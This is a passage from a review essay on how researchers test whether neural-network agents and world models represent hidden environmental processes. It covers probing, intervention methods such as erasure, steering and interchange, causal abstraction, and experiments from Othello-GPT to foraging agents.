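r(t+Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δ) + Δ² × a

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. In these simplified orbits, every sun has the same mass and the planet's own mass plays no part, so the acceleration amounts to the force. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. Everything else in an accurate forecast comes from the force, so a network with two positions has to compute something equivalent to it.

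The reply shows that the network's design and the history available to it can determine which account of a process it learns. The network with the longer history made better long-range forecasts, so training for accuracy alone would favour the ellipse over the force, which is a problem for the view that prediction is enough. Liu and colleagues reasonably expect the force-based network to perform better in situations unlike its training. Their probes showed that a network can be made to encode the law, but they did not test whether it would reuse the law on a new task.

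### Identical outputs from different internals

A network might also fail to reuse a state because it has several partial copies of it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) calls this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if separate parts of the network do the same job in different contexts, and entangled if changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. A forager with this problem might have separate records of richness for each half of the map, and adjusting one record might disrupt its memory of where its nest is.

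Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that each draw a single picture by turning the coordinates of a point into a colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers took a second network with the same layout but random connections and trained it to copy the skull in the usual way, by gradually reducing its errors. The two pictures were practically identical.

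The networks were very different internally. The bred network established the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and used it in the later ones. Changing one of its connections could open the mouth or close an eye while leaving a recognisable skull. In the trained copy, symmetry appeared only in the final output, and changing a connection distorted the picture in ways that made no visual sense. Kumar and colleagues also examined combinations of neurons in the trained network, in case these were more orderly than single neurons, and still found disorder.

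The comparison proves that networks can behave perfectly with very different internal organisation, but it is weaker evidence of how often agents have this problem. The paper analyses three pictures in depth, and the networks have no memory, body or changing environment. The copy was also trained to draw only one picture, so nothing in its training favoured sharing anything between the two sides of the skull. An agent that meets the same process in many places is under more pressure to handle it in one way, particularly if its memory is small. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training always produces fractured representations, and they present their idea as a hypothesis about larger networks.

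### Learning about things that don't matter yet

The oldest test of reuse comes from experiments with rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty wandered through mazes and ignored the food and water there. When the experimenters later put them back in the mazes hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the food or water they needed. Psychologists call it latent learning when an animal learns something it has no use for at the time and applies it when its needs change.

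Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, built a version for artificial agents. Each maze was a grid of rooms containing 20 objects, and the agent saw only the five-by-five area around it. During training it had to find 15 of the objects on request. It often passed the other five, which differed from maze to maze, but never had to go to them. In the test, it had to find one of those five. Some agents learned from reward in 3,072 mazes, while others learned to imitate ideal routes in 100 mazes.

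Both kinds of agent were much worse at finding the neglected objects than at reaching familiar ones from new starting points. Their training had still covered the neglected objects, because the reward-trained agents also had to reconstruct everything they saw, and the imitators had to predict their observations as well as their moves. Predicting or reconstructing an object's appearance was therefore not enough to let the agents use its location for a new goal.

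A simpler experiment shows that a network can store knowledge without being able to use it in a new task. Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on thousands of codebooks, each of which paired 40 symbols with their translations. For some codebooks, the network learned the full list of pairs but was never trained to translate certain symbols. It could later recite the list correctly, and it could translate those symbols when the list was included in its input. Without the list, it almost always failed to translate them.

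Lampinen and colleagues addressed this with episodic memory, a store of particular past experiences that the agent can retrieve. They gave the network relevant past examples alongside each new problem. This largely solved the codebook task and clearly improved the search for neglected objects, though the network still succeeded far less often with these than with familiar ones. Irrelevant examples did not help in a similar language task. Networks also needed practice in using information from earlier in the same episode. Without that practice, even networks with relevant memories solved only about 6 per cent of the hardest codebook problems.

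The remedy is incomplete because the experimenters chose which experiences to retrieve. For the agents that learned by imitation, they selected past trips through the same maze that included the required object and began at or near the agent's present position. An animal has to find the right memory itself. Lampinen and colleagues deliberately set this problem aside, but they mention an alternative in which an agent rehearses routes to other possible goals while it is still learning. The agent then doesn't have to search for the right memory later, but it has to guess which goals might matter.

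Learning without retrieval does not always fail, either. In another test by Lampinen and colleagues, networks generalized fairly well to unfamiliar cases when related facts pointed to the answer. If every other bird in the training data has wings, for example, a network can guess that eagles do too. Performance dropped when the researchers reduced these associations.

These results differ from those of the blind navigators partly because the information was stored in a different place. Wijmans and colleagues placed the record of a recent trip directly into the second agent's active memory, where it could influence every move. The agents that struggled with neglected objects had to rely on changes that many past trips had made to their connections. Lampinen and colleagues helped the reward-trained agents by supplying memory states saved from earlier episodes, which is quite similar to a transplant.

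A forager's current belief about a patch is in its active memory, so it is easier to reuse in a new situation than knowledge stored in the forager's connections. If the forager has learned to use that memory for several purposes, it may well be able to use it for another. But if a forager passes a pool every day and has never been thirsty, learning to predict the sight of the pool might store information in its connections without making the forager any better at finding water when it first needs some.

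## Whether changing the state changes what the agent does

Even if a probe can accurately read a forager's current memory of a food patch, that memory may not guide the forager. Harding's criterion of use therefore calls for interventions, in which an experimenter changes the memory and observes what the forager then forecasts or does.

### Why readable information can go unused

Suppose the forager has two memory units. The first, h₁, follows its energy. The second, h₂, is high when the forager has recently smelled food at the patch. The part of the network that chooses actions computes its preference for going back as

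preference = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂

If training left u₂ at zero, h₂ has no influence on the choice, even though a probe can read the patch from h₂ as accurately as the evidence allows. This can easily happen because random connections preserve traces of past inputs whether or not the task requires them. And if an agent learns both to predict its sensory inputs and to earn reward, learning to predict may keep h₂ accurate without the agent's actions ever coming to depend on it.

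Even with u₂ at zero, h₂ may matter in a recurrent network, because it can feed into h₁ at the next step and affect the action then. Experimenters therefore have to follow the effects of an edit over time. An edit may also seem to do nothing because the network has a second copy of the information, or because the senses replace what the experimenter removed. The best time to edit the forager's memory is when the forager is out of range and can't sniff again.

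### Erasing, pushing and swapping

Suppose the forager sniffed a patch one step ago and smelled something. It now has to choose between feeding there and feeding at a second patch it knows nothing about. It assigns a probability of 0.682 to the first patch being rich and 0.5 to the second, so it should choose the first.

The simplest intervention erases the memory. If w is a direction of length 1 along which the memories for "rich" and "poor" differ, and the memory averages zero along it, the experimenter computes

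h′ = h − (w·h)w

which removes whatever the memory contained along w. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced a test of this kind for language models, which they called amnesic probing. A forager that relied on the memory should lose its preference between the patches. Over many episodes, a forager that goes back after a smell and tries the second patch otherwise will choose a rich patch 60 per cent of the time. After erasure, that should fall to 50 per cent. This is the weakest of the tests, because almost any damage to a network can make it perform worse.

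A stronger test pushes the state along the probe's direction:

h′ = h + αw

where α sets the size of the push. The effect should now be specific as well as noticeable. A push towards "poor" should send the forager to the second patch once its belief about the first drops below 0.5. A push towards "rich" should raise its forecast of a smell at the first patch, but never above 0.8, the probability of a smell when the patch is rich. A forecast of 0.95 would mean that the push had changed something other than the belief about the patch.

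The most demanding test is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the agent's state with the same part from another episode. The experimenter runs a second episode in which the forager smells nothing, then copies the part of its memory that supposedly holds the patch's condition into the first episode. Because the network produced the copied values, the experimenter doesn't have to choose how much to change the memory, and the predicted result is exact. Swapping the whole memory would prove much less, because it would also carry over the forager's energy and position.

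| Edit made one step after a smell | Belief that the first patch is rich | Forecast of a smell there | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.682 | 0.641 | First patch |
| Erase the memory | 0.5 | 0.55 | No preference |
| Push towards "poor" | Falls from 0.682 towards 0 | Falls from 0.641 towards 0.3 | Second patch once belief is below 0.5 |
| Swap in the memory of smelling nothing | 0.278 | 0.439 | Second patch |

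These tests all need controls. A push of equal size in a random direction shows how much any disturbance of that size would change the agent's behaviour. This control is weak in a large memory because a random push moves the state only slightly along any given direction, typically by about 7 per cent of the push's length with 192 units. A stricter control is to edit the wrong target. For example, changing the memory of the second patch should not change the forecast for the first. The edit should also leave unrelated abilities intact. If the forager starts walking into walls afterwards, the edit has affected more than the intended belief.

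### Editing learned simulators

Othello-GPT is the best-known early case of editing a learned world state. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. A probe could decode the contents of each square from the network's activity with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the activity until the probe's output showed one disc as changed, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions. The network only predicts legal moves and does not play to win. The board is hidden from it but, unlike a food patch, changes only through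 the moves given to the network.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) applied similar methods to IRIS and DIAMOND, two systems that learn to simulate Atari games. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next ones, while DIAMOND generates images by gradually removing noise. Zhang studied them as simulators, so no agent in the experiment chose actions to achieve a goal. The variables were visible game states in Breakout and Pong, such as the position of the ball or paddle.

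Both simulators represented these variables in a nearly linear form. In Breakout, a linear probe on IRIS explained 85 per cent of the variation in the ball's horizontal position, and a more powerful probe explained 91 per cent. A probe on the raw pixels failed completely, so the simulator had made the ball's position easier to read. But the part of IRIS that encodes single images already accounted for 83 per cent, so the part that makes predictions can have added little. The almost perfect scores for the paddle and the points total are even less informative, because a linear probe could read those from the raw pixels too.

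Zhang then pushed the state of one layer of IRIS along the probes' directions while it simulated Breakout. The size of the push correlated at about 0.97 with the size of the change in the predictions, measured by KL divergence. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the simulator uses the representations, but a random direction could produce the same correlation, and Zhang did not report testing one. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small push in any direction that affects the output, and for evenly spaced pushes starting from zero, the correlation between the size of a push and its square is already about 0.97. The result also doesn't show whether the predicted ball moved the way the push should have moved it.

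More informatively, pushes along the paddle's direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as pushes of the same size along the ball's direction, so the predictions are more sensitive to some directions than to others. This would be good evidence that the model uses the paddle's direction if the predicted paddle had also moved to the intended place.

### One edit and a whole trajectory

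Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, set a stricter test by asking whether a single edit could put a simulator on an intended new course that it would then continue without further edits. At the food patch, this would mean changing the forager's memory once, just after it has smelled nothing, so that the memory matches what it would have been after a smell. If the forager then stays out of range, its belief should fade as it would after a real smell, without further edits to the memory.

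The simulator was a recurrent network with 192 memory values that modelled two discs moving and colliding in a square arena. It received noisy readings of the discs' positions and velocities in the first five frames and again at the moment of the edit. It then had to predict twelve steps without observations. It only simulated, and all its action inputs were zero.

To design the edits, Liu and Chen compared pairs of runs with the same history but a different velocity for one disc at the chosen moment. They found a few directions that captured most of the resulting differences in the network's memory. A linear formula converted any requested change in velocity into a change to the memory along those directions. The formula used the discs' current positions and velocities, but not the memory the network would have had after a real change.

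The edits failed the test when they used one or two directions and passed with four, the next number Liu and Chen tried. They then applied the procedure, without further changes, to three newly trained networks. Two passed whether or not the discs later touched, and the third passed only when they did. The main controls, which were leaving the memory alone, pushing it equally far in a random direction, and using an edit intended for the other disc, did not produce the requested trajectory.

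A formula learned only from changes to one component of a disc's velocity could also change both components at once. It succeeded in about 90 per cent of cases, even in networks never trained on such double changes. This is a modest form of reuse, because the combination is new but the discs and the kind of change are familiar.

The network also stores velocity outside the four directions. According to a linear approximation of the network's dynamics, only 2 to 3 per cent of an edit's influence remained in those directions one step later, and the rest had spread through the memory. Liu and Chen describe the directions as an entry point. An experimenter who checked only those directions after one step might wrongly conclude that the edit had vanished.

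Liu and Chen also tried to change a disc's position in three networks. The predictions passed the basic test in all three, but they also passed after a random push and with no edit. Without these comparisons, the failed method would have appeared to work.

This experiment resembles the food patch in that the discs keep moving by their own rules while the network receives no observations. But the network could observe velocity at the moment of the edit, and the arena contained no randomness that would make even a good memory less reliable over time. The network's training also included the discs' true positions and velocities, and half the examples showed what happens after a sudden change in velocity. The experiment shows that a network can correctly update an edited state as time passes, but not that it would have learned to do so from observations alone.

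### Changing the memory of an agent that navigates

Editing an agent's state can also change what it does. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, evolved agents that had to find a goal in ten-by-ten mazes while seeing only the three-by-three area around them. When an agent reached the goal, it went back to the start with its memory intact, so it could improve its route. Selection favoured agents that took a short route on their last attempt. The best agents reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 new mazes.

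To find which parts of an agent's 128 memory values mattered, Jin and Jia drew each of the agent's routes as a small blurred picture and searched for combinations of memory values that varied with combinations of pixels. The first ten pairs of combinations all had correlations above 0.8. They treated the memory combinations in these pairs as the most informative dimensions and intervened on them.

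An agent normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route, but only about 50 when Jin and Jia gave it the memory that went with the best route through that maze. It still took about 50 when they kept only the most informative dimensions of that memory and replaced the rest with random values. When they randomised the informative dimensions and kept the others, the agent again needed about 250.

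This is good evidence that those dimensions carried the benefit of the transferred memory, but weaker evidence that ordinary navigation depends on them. Jin and Jia say in their introduction that disturbing these dimensions doubled path length and halved success, but the distributions they report show only a return to normal speed. One would expect that return, because an agent that has lost its knowledge of a maze can explore it again.

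Jin and Jia chose the memory's dimensions because they matched the agent's routes, so the memory might also hold only a good sequence of moves rather than a map of the maze. In either case, it doesn't represent a hidden process like the food patch, because the maze's walls never move, even though the agent can't see the whole maze at once. A fairer test for a map would be to block the best route after the transfer and check whether the agent immediately takes the next best one. An agent with only a stored sequence would have to start exploring.

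### Steering an agent by its plans

The most convincing control over an acting agent comes from work on plans. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Some pushes are irreversible, so it helps to think ahead. The agent was "model-free", meaning its designers had not given it a component for predicting the results of actions. It learned from reward, using a recurrent network that updated its memory three times before every move.

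The network had a block of memory for each square of the board. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to read two things from each block: the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The probes did much better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

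These routes looked like plans under construction. The agent extended them forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and it sometimes replaced a short route that would not work with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the plans became more accurate. During training, readable plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from such pauses.

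Bush and colleagues tested whether the plans guided behaviour by designing puzzles with a short route and a longer one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the agent's state at the squares on the short route, and the vector for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. Edits that merely disrupted the agent therefore did not count, because it still had to push every box onto a target. For comparison, they also tried random vectors of similar size.

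| Layer edited | Agent's own route, probe vectors | Agent's own route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set to another. Simply disturbing the short route may sometimes have been enough to make the agent avoid it. Edits with the probe vectors led the agent to move boxes along the long route 56 per cent of the time, but that figure would be misleading without the 31 per cent for random vectors. The probe vectors still did better in every layer, by a large margin in most. The researchers had to repeat the edits as the agent moved, which makes this a weaker demonstration than a single edit that the network carries forward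 by itself.

Sokoban also differs from foraging in what the agent needs to represent. The whole board is visible, and the plan concerns the agent's own future actions. Changing a forager's plan from "go back" to "go elsewhere" would change its behaviour whether or not it had any belief about the patch. To learn about the belief, an experimenter would have to change it and check whether the plan changed as a result.

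### Edits that create unfamiliar states

An edit can push a network into a state that it never reaches by itself, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Large pushes along a probe's direction are the most likely to cause this problem. Interchange interventions are less likely to cause it, but they still can. For example, if the forager's memory stores both its last smell and its belief about the patch, swapping only the belief can produce a combination that no real episode would.

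Results from Othello-GPT partly answer this objection. Li and colleagues also edited the network to represent 1,000 boards that legal play can never produce. It averaged 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The network therefore applied the rules of the game correctly to situations outside its experience, as one would hope from a model of the board. An unfamiliar state can still be meaningful, but the experimenter has to show that the network responds to it sensibly.

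Li and colleagues also found that the layer after the first edit sometimes changed the disc back. The network was still receiving information about the original board from earlier moves. The researchers had to repeat the edit in later layers to make it last. The reversal suggests that the network was combining the edited state with other information, but it also means that the final prediction came after several edits.

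### Edits that work through an unused pathway

A subtler problem is the subspace illusion, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in a 2024 paper. Editing a network's internal state along one direction can change behaviour even when the network never uses that direction to carry the information being studied.

In a simple forager, unit a might be 1 after a smell and −1 after no smell, but have no connection to the choice of action. Unit b could be strongly connected to the choice but stay at 0 in every ordinary episode, while other parts of the network control the action. Swapping either unit's value between ordinary episodes doesn't change what the forager does, because a has no connection to the choice and swapping b replaces 0 with 0.

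Now suppose the experimenter swaps the state along the diagonal direction, which gives the two units equal weight. The memory of smelling nothing is (−1, 0), and the memory of a smell is (1, 0). Replacing the diagonal part of the first with the diagonal part of the second gives (0, 1). This switches on b, so the forager goes back to the patch. An experimenter who looked only at the result would conclude that the forager had been using its memory of the smell.

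Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most people would accept. They attributed the illusions that Makelov's group had found in practice to how it trained and evaluated its edits. An experimenter can still check for the problem by splitting the direction into its parts. In the example, one part varies with the smell but has no effect, while the other produces the effect and stays the same whatever the smell.

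*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that rotations and other linear maps can still pick up spurious features. In one of its examples, a neuron has no causal role, while a separate direction controls whether a verb is singular or plural. A map can combine the two into one feature. Editing that feature changes the verb, so the neuron seems to have an effect that actually comes from the direction.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

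Interchange interventions also support the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. An experimenter proposes an algorithm, such as "store whether the patch is rich, then choose a patch", and maps the network's states to the algorithm's variables. If swapping a variable's value in the network has the same effect as swapping it in the algorithm, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network. Researchers call this approach causal abstraction and score the match by the share of swaps that give the predicted result.

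Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test becomes trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complex. A network that solves the task can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task that fits within its layers, provided that different inputs always lead to different states in every layer, every output is reachable from every layer, and a few milder conditions hold.

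An unrestricted map, like an overly powerful probe, can perform the inference itself. From any memory that preserves the forager's history of sniffs, it can compute whether the patch is probably rich, swap that answer, and then find a memory that happens to make the network choose the required patch. The network only needs to have distinct states and be able to produce each action.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the network has to name the recipient. With a complex map, language models with random connections scored 100 per cent on the swaps, although they couldn't do the task. Small, fully trained models that still couldn't do the task scored lower than the random ones, so the score wasn't measuring what the networks had learned.

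One reply is that a map should work in cases outside its training data. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that an experimenter could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their learned map on names absent from its training data, it failed. They acknowledge that generalisation should therefore be central to such tests.

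Another reply is to allow only linear maps, as the interventions on directions do. In the same experiments, the success of linear maps followed the network's own ability much more closely as training went on. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify it formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task. Another reason for caution is that some of the spurious matches in *Parasite Features* are linear.

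It also isn't clear that linear maps are enough. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case in which a pretrained large language model represented a causal variable non-linearly. But it describes small recurrent networks that stored sequences of symbols in a clearly non-linear way, and these networks are closer to a forager's memory than a language model is. The paper connects the question of which maps to allow with that of which changes to a network should count as evidence.

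Work on Othello-GPT shows that a representation can seem non-linear because the experimenter probed for the wrong variable. When Li and colleagues used linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, the probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. Linear probes reached 99 per cent accuracy in later work that classified discs by whether they belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, used these linear directions to edit several squares at once and reduced the errors almost to zero. However, they compared the edits with making no edit, and they tried ten strengths for each edit in every test case, which makes a good result easier to get. A random direction with the same choice of strengths would have been a fairer comparison.

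*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every corresponding intervention, this does not establish which part of the network represents which variable. A stricter kind of match requires each variable to have its own separate part of the network. An experimenter could then replace the part of the forager's network that represents the patch without changing the parts that represent energy and position.

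An experimenter could combine these replies by fitting a linear map to the forager's memories of some patches and using it to swap memories of others. The same procedure should fail on an untrained copy of the network. If the trained forager chose the patch that the swapped memory favoured, and its forecasts then faded at the right rate, it would be hard to argue that the result came from the map rather than from what the network had learned.

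## Whether the state stands for the process, its cues or its payoff

A forager could pass all of these tests without settling what its memory represents. Suppose the value of one memory unit rises when the forager smells food. One step later, a probe can read the patch's condition from that unit with 70 per cent accuracy, the highest possible. The forager uses the same unit at patches it has never visited, and copying in the unit's value from another episode makes the forager go to a different patch. These results would be the same whether the unit represented the patch being rich, the smell of food or a meal worth having.

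Philosophers disagree in the same way about the frog's signal for a passing fly. Experimenters with a simulated forager have an advantage because they can change the patch, the smell and the value of food one at a time.

### Varying the patch, the smell and the value of food

A scent pump can add a smell to a poor patch, and a filter can remove it from a rich one. The value of food depends on hunger. Suppose a rich patch always supplies a meal of 3 units and a poor one supplies nothing. Under Keramati and Gutkin's squared measure of drive, the meal's reward is 27 if the forager's energy deficit is 6, but only 3 if the deficit is 2.

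The forager has also learned that rich patches tend to look green, with the same probabilities as for the smell, and that wind carries all scent away. The table shows the value each kind of state should have one step after the forager leaves the patch.

| What happened | State about the patch: chance that it is rich | State about the past cue: was there a smell? | State about the coming cue: chance of a smell on return | State about the payoff: expected reward from a bite |
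|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smell at a rich patch, forager hungry | 0.682 | Yes | 0.641 | 18.4 |
| Smell pumped into a poor patch, forager hungry | 0.682 | Yes | 0.641 | 18.4 |
| Smell filtered out at a rich patch, forager hungry | 0.278 | No | 0.439 | 7.5 |
| Smell at a rich patch, forager nearly full | 0.682 | Yes | 0.641 | 2.0 |
| Green colour but no sniff, forager hungry | 0.682 | No | 0.641 | 18.4 |
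| Smell at a rich patch, then wind, forager hungry | 0.682 | Yes | 0 | 18.4 |

The first two rows are identical because no internal state can respond to a difference that the forager hasn't sensed. An experimenter who secretly changed the patch and expected the memory to change too would wrongly fail every agent. The patch's true condition still determines whether a state about the patch is right.

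Filtering out the smell changes every column, so it doesn't separate the candidates either, but the last three rows do. Hunger changes only the payoff. The green colour has the same effect as a smell on everything except a record of past smells, and wind changes only the forecast of the next smell. These rows don't rule out that the memory is about "smell or green". Its rate of fading is relevant to that possibility, because nothing about recording past cues would make the memory fade by a factor of 0.8 per step, or fade faster in a world where patches switch more often.

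In these tests, the experimenter has to measure the forager's memory directly, not just its behavior, because a forager that is no longer hungry may avoid a patch it still remembers as rich.

Hunger can also alter a state that doesn't stand for payoff. In *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*, Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) built a forager with a limited amount of accuracy to spread over four readings of its own body. When it spread accuracy evenly, each reading was right 65 per cent of the time, and the forager survived 20 per cent of trials. When it concentrated on its most urgent need, that reading was right 90 per cent of the time and the others 57 per cent, and it survived 41 per cent of trials. The experiment shows that sensing can reasonably depend on need, but it doesn't test whether the forager's beliefs about its body would form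 unaided, because the designers built them in.

Suppose hunger sharpened the forager's sense of smell, so that it smelled something with probability 0.9 at a rich patch and 0.2 at a poor one. After a smell, its belief that the patch is rich would be 0.818 instead of 0.727, but the belief would still be about the patch. An experimenter can distinguish this effect from a change in expected reward by checking sniffs that detect nothing. After such a sniff, a sharper sense lowers the belief from 0.222 to 0.111, whereas hunger raises the expected reward whether or not there was a smell.

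### Planting a false cue

A smell pumped into a poor patch can falsely signal a rich one. The agent's resulting memory is wrong only if it represents the patch rather than the smell, so the false cue alone can't show which of the two it represents. The evidence for that comes from what later corrects the memory.

Suppose the hungry forager goes back and takes a bite while the pump is still running. It finds no food, which proves that the patch is poor. A belief that the patch is rich should then drop to zero despite the smell, whereas a record of the smell should not change. After one step away, the belief should rise to 0.1, since the patch may have switched.

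The empty bite also removes the expected reward, so another test is needed to separate the patch from the payoff. The forager can sniff when nearly full and then lose energy while out of range. If it has kept a belief of 0.682 about the patch, its expected reward should rise from 2.0 to 18.4 as soon as its deficit reaches 6. If it stored only the low payoff, it would continue to treat the patch as barely worth visiting. A rise in expected reward without another sniff would be a form of latent learning, as in the maze experiments with rats.

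Showing that a graded belief is wrong takes many trials. If the pump runs on every visit, the forager detects the smell every time it sniffs, but the patch is rich only half the time, so the forager's belief is too high by 0.227 on average. The experimenter has to stop the forager from learning during these trials, or the forager may learn that the smell no longer indicates whether the patch is rich and correct its belief.

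### Hayes's foragers

Hayes's agents had to find three resources and avoid three threats within 40 steps. At each step they received noisy directions to the nearest resource and threat, their energy level, the time elapsed and a signal showing whether they were standing on a resource. Hayes also gave them a fading record of recent cues, called a trace. Some agents had recurrent networks, and others had spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as neurons do.

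The training signal was more informative than a pure survival objective. Some agents gained reward for each successful attempt to eat and lost it for failed attempts and contact with threats. Others learned by imitation, which supplies the correct actions directly. The resources and threats were partly hidden. But Hayes leaves moving threats for later work, so the grid seems to have contained no process that, like a food patch, changes by itself.

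Hayes's best score for predicting later success was 0.802, where 0.5 is chance, and it came from one of the spiking agents. The averages across agents show how much of this predictive information was already in the sensor readings.

| What the probe received | Later success | Low energy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings | 0.757 | 1.000 |
| Sensor readings without energy | 0.691 | 0.663 |
| Trace of recent cues | 0.841 | 0.798 |
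| Internal dynamics | 0.760 | 0.952 |
| Core of the network only | 0.660 | 0.916 |

Internal dynamics predicted success barely better than the sensor readings did. The best predictor was the trace, a form of memory that Hayes designed. An early state might also predict success simply because the agent started close to the resources.

Low energy was easy to read because the agents sensed it. Hayes removed the explicit energy terms from the probe's inputs, still got a score of 0.886 from the network's core, and takes this as a sign that energy information had spread through the network. It probably had, but the network still received the energy level at every step. This information came from a sensor, concerns the agent's body, and reveals little about the environment.

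Predicting upcoming events is a better test of whether the agents tracked their surroundings. The scores were much lower, at 0.602 for reaching a resource within five steps, 0.648 for eating one and 0.577 for hitting a threat. The last figure is hard to interpret because an agent that tracked threats well would avoid the ones it expected, leaving mostly collisions it couldn't foresee. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a threatening situation scored 0.845, but the agent also had a sensor for threats.

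Hayes then disabled parts of the trained agents. Success here meant collecting everything safely and without too many wasted attempts to eat.

| Change | Average change in the rate of success |
|---|---|
| Spiking units no longer carry activity from one step to the next | −0.447 |
| Contact signal removed | −0.373 |
| Trace removed | −0.313 |
| Memory reset at every step | −0.214 |
| Energy reading replaced with a neutral value | −0.008 |

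The agents clearly depended on information from earlier steps. But neutralising the energy reading made almost no difference, even though low energy was easy to decode from their internal states. One likely explanation is that the best policy was to collect resources quickly whatever the energy level. If so, food was about equally worth pursuing at every energy level, and changing the agents' hunger would have been a poor way to test whether the state stood for the payoff rather than the process or its cues.

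These changes removed cues or whole mechanisms. None altered the value of one internal state without changing the rest of the network, so they show what the agents needed but not what any particular state stood for. Hayes calls the result "distributed predictive control regimes", meaning broad patterns of activity that guide action, rather than symbols.

### Patches that refill out of sight

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) introduces ForageWorld, a world much closer to the food patch. The agent lives on a grid of 96 by 96 cells and sees only the 9 by 11 cells around it. It eats cows, which wander away from fixed starting points. Patches run out as the agent eats, then refill later, often out of its sight. The agent also has to drink, sleep and escape predators, and every episode takes place in a new landscape.

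The reward is a survival objective in the strict sense. At each step it equals

0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5))

where each sign is 1 above the halfway level of 5, −1 below it and 0 at exactly 5. The agent therefore earns 0.5 if all four variables are above half and 0.3 if one is below. It gets nothing directly for eating. After 3 billion steps of training, agents with a recurrent memory survived far longer than agents without one. They explored a new landscape in widening loops and then mostly travelled between patches they had already found.

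Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a linear decoder on the memory's 512 values to predict the agent's past and future positions relative to its present one. The decoder did better than chance for positions between 50 and 100 steps in the past and in the future. They interpret the predictions of future positions as evidence of planning, but the baseline was only the agent's average displacement. An agent near the eastern edge must eventually go west, so a decoder that could read the present position from the memory would beat this baseline even if the agent had no plan. A stricter baseline would use the agent's current position and direction of travel.

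The way the agents learned their position matters even more. Besides the survival objective, they were trained to state their position relative to the starting point. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call this position prediction, but the simulator supplied the correct position at each step as a label, so the agents were not forecasting future sensations. When the agents were trained on the survival objective alone, a linear decoder could read their position no better than chance.

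Agents without the labels still moved in much the same way, though they did worse in large arenas. Either they tracked position in a form that the decoder couldn't read, or they largely managed without tracking it. The second possibility fits the view that survival often doesn't require a stored map. In either case, the agent's own position is not a hidden process in the environment, because it changes only when the agent moves.

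The evidence about the patches is behavioural. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared the patch where the agent ate with others it had visited, across 7,978 return visits by five agents. Agents favoured patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows. They slightly avoided places where they had met predators.

A later account, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026), concludes that the agent remembers each patch's abundance and plans return visits up to hundreds of steps ahead. That goes further than the decoding, which covered only position and reached 100 steps at most. The agent's choices also have simpler explanations. A recently visited patch is usually nearby, and the statistical model did not include distance as a predictor. The analysis also counted a patch as chosen only if the agent ate there, which would happen more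 often at patches with many cows even if the agent wandered at random. The agents may well remember their patches, but showing this would require a probe for the current condition of a patch that is out of view.

### Agents that evolved without an objective

Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, used no reward. Their agents collected water, energy and the material needed to reproduce, and passed on slightly altered copies of their networks. Populations reached more than 60,000. John (2026) explains in *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* that mutation was the only way an agent's network could change.

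In one world, early agents wandered inland and died, leaving large deposits of food on dry land. Agents with a compass later evolved to travel inland, eat and return to the water. This happened in every run on maps of at least 256 by 256 cells. Bejjani and colleagues had given the agents no memory, to keep the model simple, so their networks could respond only to present sensations, including a reading of the resources they carried. Although the journeys look like those of an agent that remembers where food and water are, the information that made them possible was in the compass, the landscape and the inherited connections.

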